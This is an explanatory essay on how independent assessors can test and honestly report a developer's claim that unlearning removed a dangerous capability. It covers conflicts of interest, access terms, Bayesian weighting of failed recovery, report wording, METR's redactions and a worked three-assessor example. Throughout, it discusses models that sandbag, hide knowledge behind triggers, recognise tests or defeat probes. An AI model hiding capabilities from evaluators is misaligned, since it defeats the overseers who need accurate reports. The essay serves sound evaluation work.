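Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Its arrangement with Accenture creates a different financial tie, because each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. A partner with that much at stake may find it harder to publish a damaging result. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

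Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but he thinks the new arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire may be a very good choice for helping a developer find leftover knowledge of the manual, but a worse one for certifying to the public that none is left.

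Social ties are harder to remove. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. He compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. METR's disclosure partly addresses the problem because it lets readers judge the risk. OpenAI's protocols for its own assessors go a little further by including conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

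These ties matter most when the result depends on judgement, as with METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research. They affect a recovery test less if both sides agree on the questions, the budget and the reference model beforehand. A friendly assessor could still choose weak training files, so a second team should be able to inspect them and repeat a few runs.

The most serious objection is that developers can revoke access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Gyges points out that METR has no comparable authority. METR could not order Anthropic to continue the arrangement. The evaluators' main protection is publicity. METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted material, Apollo Research can explain the limits on its work, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. Transluce can also take disputes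 to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. Publicity discourages developers from refusing requests, but evaluators still lack the evidence when a developer refuses.

A one-off removal check can reduce this risk by fixing the access before the work starts. For the 500-compound manual, the assessor could negotiate these terms:

| Term to negotiate | Nearest precedent | What the assessor should add |
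|---|---|---|
| Versions without safety measures | OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity tests of GPT-5 | Written confirmation that each version went through the unlearning |
| Earlier checkpoints and training records | Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | The checkpoint from immediately before the unlearning |
| Fine-tuning | The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments | The right to choose the training files and watch reruns |
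| Enough time | 20 business days under the EU Code | A clock that stops while the developer fixes a broken service |
| Freedom to publish bad results | Apollo Research's limit on redactions | Permission to publish scores for unreleased versions |
| A record of refusals | Transluce's right to report declined requests | The same right if the developer ends the test early |

The assessor should try to settle the last two terms first, because a developer that agrees to the test but controls whether anyone learns the result has conceded little.

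## What an assessor can responsibly conclude at each level of access

An assessor who has negotiated the right to publish still has to decide how much the results justify.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

If the model can name the colours of certain compounds and a reference model cannot after the same prompts or training, the capability is still present, whether the assessor had an ordinary account or the full weights. Failure to recover the capability shows only that the methods tried did not bring it out within the budget allowed.

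Even a successful attempt to recover the capability refutes only the claims that cover the method used. If fine-tuning recovers "violet", the developer can no longer claim that the capability is absent or that its removal withstands training, but the product may still withhold the answer and every prompt may still fail to elicit it.

Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how uneven the two results are. Suppose that before the test the assessor thinks it equally likely that the model is hiding the manual and that it has lost it. Let *s* be the chance that the check recovers a hidden manual, and suppose the check gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of models that have lost it. After a successful recovery, the probability that the manual is still in the model is *s*/(*s* + 0.01). After a failed one, it is

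(1 − *s*) / [(1 − *s*) + 0.99]

| Chance that the check recovers a hidden manual | Probability that the manual is there after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 9% |
| 20% | 95% | 45% |
| 1% (no better than a false alarm) | 50% | 50% |

A success with the 20 per cent check is nearly as convincing as one with the 90 per cent check, but a failure is very weak evidence. The bottom row roughly matches the case of someone sending ordinary prompts to a model that needs a secret trigger to show the capability. Those prompts will fail whether or not the manual is there, so ten thousand failures are no better evidence than one.

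Nobody knows *s* for ways of hiding knowledge that have not yet been observed. A password-locked control gives an estimate for one kind of hiding, and a model that sandbags without being deliberately trained to may be harder to unlock. It would therefore be a mistake to report "9 per cent" as a measured result. The calculation is still worth doing because it makes the assessor consider how likely the check was to succeed if the manual was there.

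### Wording a clean result

In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to ask what a developer actually tested and whether it matches the claim. They give the example of GPQA, a respected set of science questions, because people often use its results to support inflated claims about reasoning. Removal claims can lead to the opposite mistake of treating a low score on some questions as evidence of everything the model could do.

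The table gives wording for a clean result on the chemistry manual, with an overstatement to avoid beside each. The figures are invented.

| Access used | Wording the result supports | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | "We asked about 500 compounds in 20 wordings, with filters and refusal training off. The model was right no more often than a reference model." | "The model lacks the capability." |
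| Log-probabilities | "In the 20 wordings tried, the correct option had the highest probability in 26 per cent of questions. Guessing gives 25." | "The answers are not in the model." |
| Fine-tuning | "After training on up to 2,000 examples, for up to 500 steps and in up to 20 attempts, the model scored 3 points above the reference model on 100 held-out compounds. The true gap could be as large as 16 points." | "Retraining cannot restore the capability." |
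| Activations | "For the prompts tried, our probes did no better on this model than on a reference model. We did not retrain the model." | "The knowledge is gone from the weights." |
| Full weights with records | "No prompt, training run or edit within the listed budgets distinguished the model from a reference model. We searched the reference model's training data and found no copy of the manual." | "The capability is permanently absent." |

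The overstatements all make claims about the model, while the wordings beside them report a search and its result. "We found no evidence of the capability" is safer than "the model lacks the capability", but an assessor could honestly write it after asking only three questions. The sentence itself therefore has to include numbers showing how extensive the search was. If they appear only in an appendix, the developer's press office will probably quote the sentence without them.

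The fine-tuning wording includes the 16 points because readers otherwise couldn't tell whether there was no difference or the test had too few questions to detect one. Similarly, the 3/*n* bound shows how much a test of replies could have missed, though only for prompts like those in the sample.

The activations row includes "We did not retrain the model" even though the assessor never claimed to have done so. RMU-treated models can pass a probe and still fail a recovery test, and a reader who does not know this will assume that probing the model's internals is the stronger test.

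Only the last wording supports absence, and it does not prove it, because another attack might still work.

### What every report should state

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks evaluators to disclose how they worked, what they found, what access they had and the terms they agreed to. For a removal claim, that disclosure has nine entries.

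| Entry | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tested | Version 4.2, with the hash of its weights | Applying the result to a later update |
| Access granted and refused | Granted: log-probabilities and fine-tuning. Refused: activations and training records | Assuming that the assessor looked inside the model and found nothing |
| Filters and refusal training | Both off, except for the first 1,000 questions | Mistaking a filter's effect for a change in the weights |
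| Methods | Wordings, languages, sampling settings, tools and training files | Assuming that the assessor tried an attack that nobody tried |
| Recovery budget | 2,000 examples, 500 steps, 20 attempts | Reading "resisted this training" as "resists training" |
| Controls | Reference model 33%; locked control 66%; planted facts learned in 20 of 20 jobs | Trusting a test that could not have found the manual |
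| Time | Four weeks and 300 person-hours | Taking a short search for a thorough one |
| Who ran the code | The developer's staff; the assessor watched five reruns | Overlooking a chance to tamper |
| Redactions | Two paragraphs on the unlearning method; no conclusion depends on them | Guessing at what is missing |

For skills, the methods entry should also describe the harness, which is the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of its progress and try again. In OpenAI's example, a model finishes a multi-step task in a harness that saves its state and retries failed actions, but never finishes it in a simpler one. A poor harness could make a model that is capable of breaking into a network look harmless, though it would hardly affect a test of whether the model can name the colour of tervane.

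The checkpoint entry should also say that a clean result on the released version doesn't cover any copy from before the unlearning that staff still use. Apollo Research warns that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release.

A report also needs to explain why the result bears on safety. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a forum post about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, says the companies usually don't explain why results that often look strong are supposed to show safety, especially for biological and cyber capabilities. An assessor can avoid this by writing down before the test which score would refute the claim, and publishing that threshold with the result.

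An assessor can disclose the limits of a review in a few lines. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, that their review was relatively lightweight, and that Anthropic could have vetoed it but redacted nothing. From those lines alone, a reader knows not to treat the review as a test of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also marks where non-public evidence informed a conclusion, which is another useful practice.

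Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard form for such information in *Audit Cards*. An audit card accompanies an evaluation and describes who the auditor is, what the evaluation covers, its methods, the resources and access the auditor had, how the process was protected from interference, and how others can review the work. Most of the published evaluations they examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest or the type of access. For a removal check, a card would supplement the nine entries with the assessor's identity, funding and ties to the developer, and the name of whoever reviewed the work.

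### Assurance levels and expiry

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can give. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, and at AAL-4 they can rule out materially significant deception by the company.

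AAL-1 corresponds to current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally out of reach for now, so no assessor today should imply that a removal report rules out deception by the developer.

An assurance level does not indicate how hard the assessor tried to restore the capability. If the developer's staff ran all 80 training jobs in a thorough recovery test, the reader could still have to rely on their honesty. An assessor with excellent access to the company's records and employees might never retrain the model. A report on a removal claim should therefore state both the assurance level and which of the four claims the assessor tested.

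Brundage and colleagues also want findings to state their conditions explicitly and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For the manual, the condition might read, "This result lapses if the developer changes the weights, lets customers train on more than 2,000 examples, or publishes the model." A fixed expiry date would be a poor substitute, because an update the next morning could bring the manual back.

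### Whether behavioural tests can verify removal

In their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that tests of a model's outputs, however well designed, cannot establish claims such as the absence of hidden objectives or "bounded catastrophic capability". This is a much stronger position than asking assessors to word their conclusions carefully.

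A model that hides a property during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so a good record cannot support the claim that the property is absent. The bottom row of the probability table above shows this case.

They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They also define an "audit gap" as the difference between the access a law or framework assumes and the access outside verifiers routinely get. They examine seven cases closely, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and in all seven, routine access falls short of what the text seems to require.

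The core of the argument is sound for prompts, because a password-locked model can fail every question that a model lacking the knowledge fails. The problem may get worse, since Apollo Research expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they recognise a test.

The argument that replies cannot distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge is weaker for a recovery test, where the assessor still sees only replies, but from a model that has had further training. A password-locked model and a model that lacks the knowledge give the same replies under ordinary questioning, but usually very different ones after training on a few demonstrations. Replies after further training can therefore reveal some hidden knowledge, though the test would still miss knowledge hidden in a way that training does not disturb.

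Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is better suited to finding hidden objectives than to verifying removal claims. They want to extend voluntary pre-release access to include linear probes, comparisons of the model before and after training, and activation patching, in which a researcher swaps activations between runs to see what changes. The before-and-after comparisons would help an assessor judge removal, but probes alone could mislead, as they did with RMU. A regulator who accepted a probe's failure to find a capability as proof of its removal would still have only fragile assurance.

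Seth and Sankarapu support the use of probes by citing a study in which probes separated honest from deceptive replies with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. Those figures may not hold for unfamiliar cases, since the probes that Goyal and colleagues trained did much worse on new kinds of lies. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that the study of models' internals is not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

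The paper's thesis is also narrower than its title suggests. It accepts that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow capability bounds with moderate consequences, and that they are sufficient to show that a capability is present. Its table of claim types has no row for the absence of a capability. A claim about tervane would probably count as narrow and moderate. A claim that a model can no longer help somebody grow a pathogen would count as catastrophic, although the tests might be identical. A mistaken clean result would do more harm in the pathogen case, so that claim needs stronger evidence before anyone relies on it.

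One reason to keep limited tests is that most people who might misuse a closed model can only send it prompts. Ten thousand failed prompts are relevant evidence about what those people could do, and they are easy to collect. But qualifications tend to get lost when a result is repeated in a press release and then written into law. Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to limit the weight given to behavioural evidence, which seems better than abandoning the tests. For instance, a rule could accept prompting results as evidence that a product withholds a capability, but not as evidence that the model lacks it.

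Deeper access does not fix an overstated conclusion either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. An evaluation team could spend six months embedded in a company with permission to do almost anything, but if it never runs a recovery test, it has no direct evidence of training resistance. A report that emphasizes deep access may even mislead readers into assuming that the assessor ran every check the access allowed. The report should list the operations the assessor carried out separately from those the developer permitted.

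### What METR disclosed about its redactions

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a useful example of how to state limits. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. It quoted Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

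Readers therefore know roughly where the gap is, but they cannot check the conclusion themselves. The main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Outsiders have to judge that range without the evidence that METR valued most.

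Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot examine why METR found none in sight. His reading is plausible, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reader could as easily suppose that the evidence was ambiguous.

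White, writing for Anthropic to the House of Commons committee that had asked for the full text, called the redactions a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the text, but not a reason to refuse to share it confidentially, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest giving the public a summarised or redacted version and giving the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators.

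METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the company's right to redact. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Even a small redaction can seriously weaken a removal report. If the developer deletes the reference model's score, "36 per cent after retraining" could mean that none of the capability returned or that quite a lot of it did. The assessor should then write: "The developer redacted the reference model's score. Our conclusion depends on that score, so readers cannot check the conclusion without it."

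### One claim and three assessors

Suppose a developer announces, "Version 4.2 has forgotten the manual." The developer sells a fine-tuning service that accepts up to 2,000 examples. It gives three assessors, Novak, Hughes and Tanaka, different levels of access.

Novak can question a helpful-only model that went through the same unlearning, with its filters off, and can read log-probabilities. She asks about all 500 compounds in 20 wordings. With the most successful wording, the model gives the correct option the highest probability for 29 per cent of the compounds. The best of 20 independent rounds of guessing would also score about 29 per cent, so this slightly above-chance score is no evidence that the model retains the knowledge.

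Hughes can read activations from version 4.2, from the checkpoint just before the unlearning and from a reference model trained without the manual. He uses PIR, the method that tests which answer a model recognises, and chooses the layer using separate questions. PIR identifies the right colour for 84 per cent of the compounds in the earlier checkpoint, 30 per cent in the reference model and 39 per cent in version 4.2. With 500 questions, the 9-point gap between version 4.2 and the reference model has a standard error of about 3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

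Tanaka can fine-tune the same three models, with data screening off. She trains each on 400 compounds within the service's limit, in 20 attempts, and tests it on the other 100. Version 4.2 reaches 58 per cent, the reference model 33 and the earlier checkpoint 70. By the formula for recovery tests, version 4.2 regained (58 − 33)/(70 − 33), or about 68 per cent, of the lost knowledge. The models also reproduced all the planted facts, so the service did train them.

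| Assessor | Statement the assessor may sign |
|---|---|
| Novak | "We put 500 questions in 20 wordings to the helpful-only form of version 4.2, with filters off. It favoured the correct answer no more often than guessing would explain. We could not retrain the model, read its activations or rule out deliberate underperformance. The result supports a claim that prompts like ours do not bring out the manual. It does not show that the model has forgotten it." |
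| Hughes | "Our readout identified the correct colour for 39 per cent of compounds in version 4.2, against 30 per cent in a model that never saw the manual. This is evidence that version 4.2 retains some of the manual, and it contradicts the developer's claim. We did not test whether anybody can turn what remains into answers." |
| Tanaka | "After training on up to 2,000 examples about 400 compounds, version 4.2 gave the correct colour for 58 of 100 others. A reference model with the same training gave 33. A customer of the developer's own service could recover much of the manual. The claim that version 4.2 has forgotten it is false." |

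The three statements are compatible. The unlearning seems to have kept the manual out of the replies and most of it out of the activations, but left enough in the weights for training to rebuild it. Novak made no mistake, since her access could not reveal what remained in the weights.

Anyone who used Hughes's figures to estimate the danger would have put it too low. The unlearning had cut PIR's lead over the reference model from 54 points to 9, which suggests that about a sixth of the knowledge was left, but Tanaka recovered about two-thirds.

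The developer may be tempted to publish only Novak's statement. Every sentence in it is true, but quoting it alone to support the word "forgotten" would be misleading once Tanaka has reported. Novak can guard against this by requiring the developer to quote her conclusion in full, including the last sentence. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum also asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ, which would allow the three to publish together.

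The developer has two honest options. It can withdraw the word "forgotten", claim instead that version 4.2 is prompt-resistant, and close the fine-tuning service for that model. Or it can repeat the unlearning with a better method and call the result version 4.3. None of the three statements would apply to the new model, and the tests would have to start again.

### When to decline to conclude

Suppose Tanaka had recovered nothing, but only 11 of her 20 retrained models had learned their planted facts. The service would have failed to train nearly half the models, so a low score on tervane would be very weak evidence that the capability was removed, and she should decline to draw a conclusion. The same applies if the locked control fails to unlock, or if version 4.2 can no longer answer ordinary chemistry questions.

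Whatever the scores, an assessor should also decline if the developer will not identify the checkpoint, or will not agree to a recovery budget when the claim is one of training resistance. An assessor with only query access should refuse to certify that a capability is absent, but can offer to report on prompt resistance instead. If the contract forbids any mention of refused access or redactions, it would be better not to sign a conclusion, because readers would assume there were none.

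Suspected sandbagging is harder to judge. An assessor who can retrain the model should do so before drawing a conclusion. An assessor with only prompt access should report the suspicion and decline to say whether the model has the capability.

These faults undermine clean results much more than recoveries. If Tanaka's 11 working jobs had recovered 58 of the 100 compounds, compared with 33 for the reference model given the same training, the nine broken jobs would not matter. An assessor can also still report a recovery if the time or budget was too small, since more of either could only have strengthened the finding.

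An assessor who declines to draw a conclusion should say so publicly. Otherwise, the developer can still announce that outside experts tested the model. Tanaka could write, "We reached no conclusion on training resistance, because 9 of 20 training jobs did not run correctly," and the developer could repair the service and ask her to try again.
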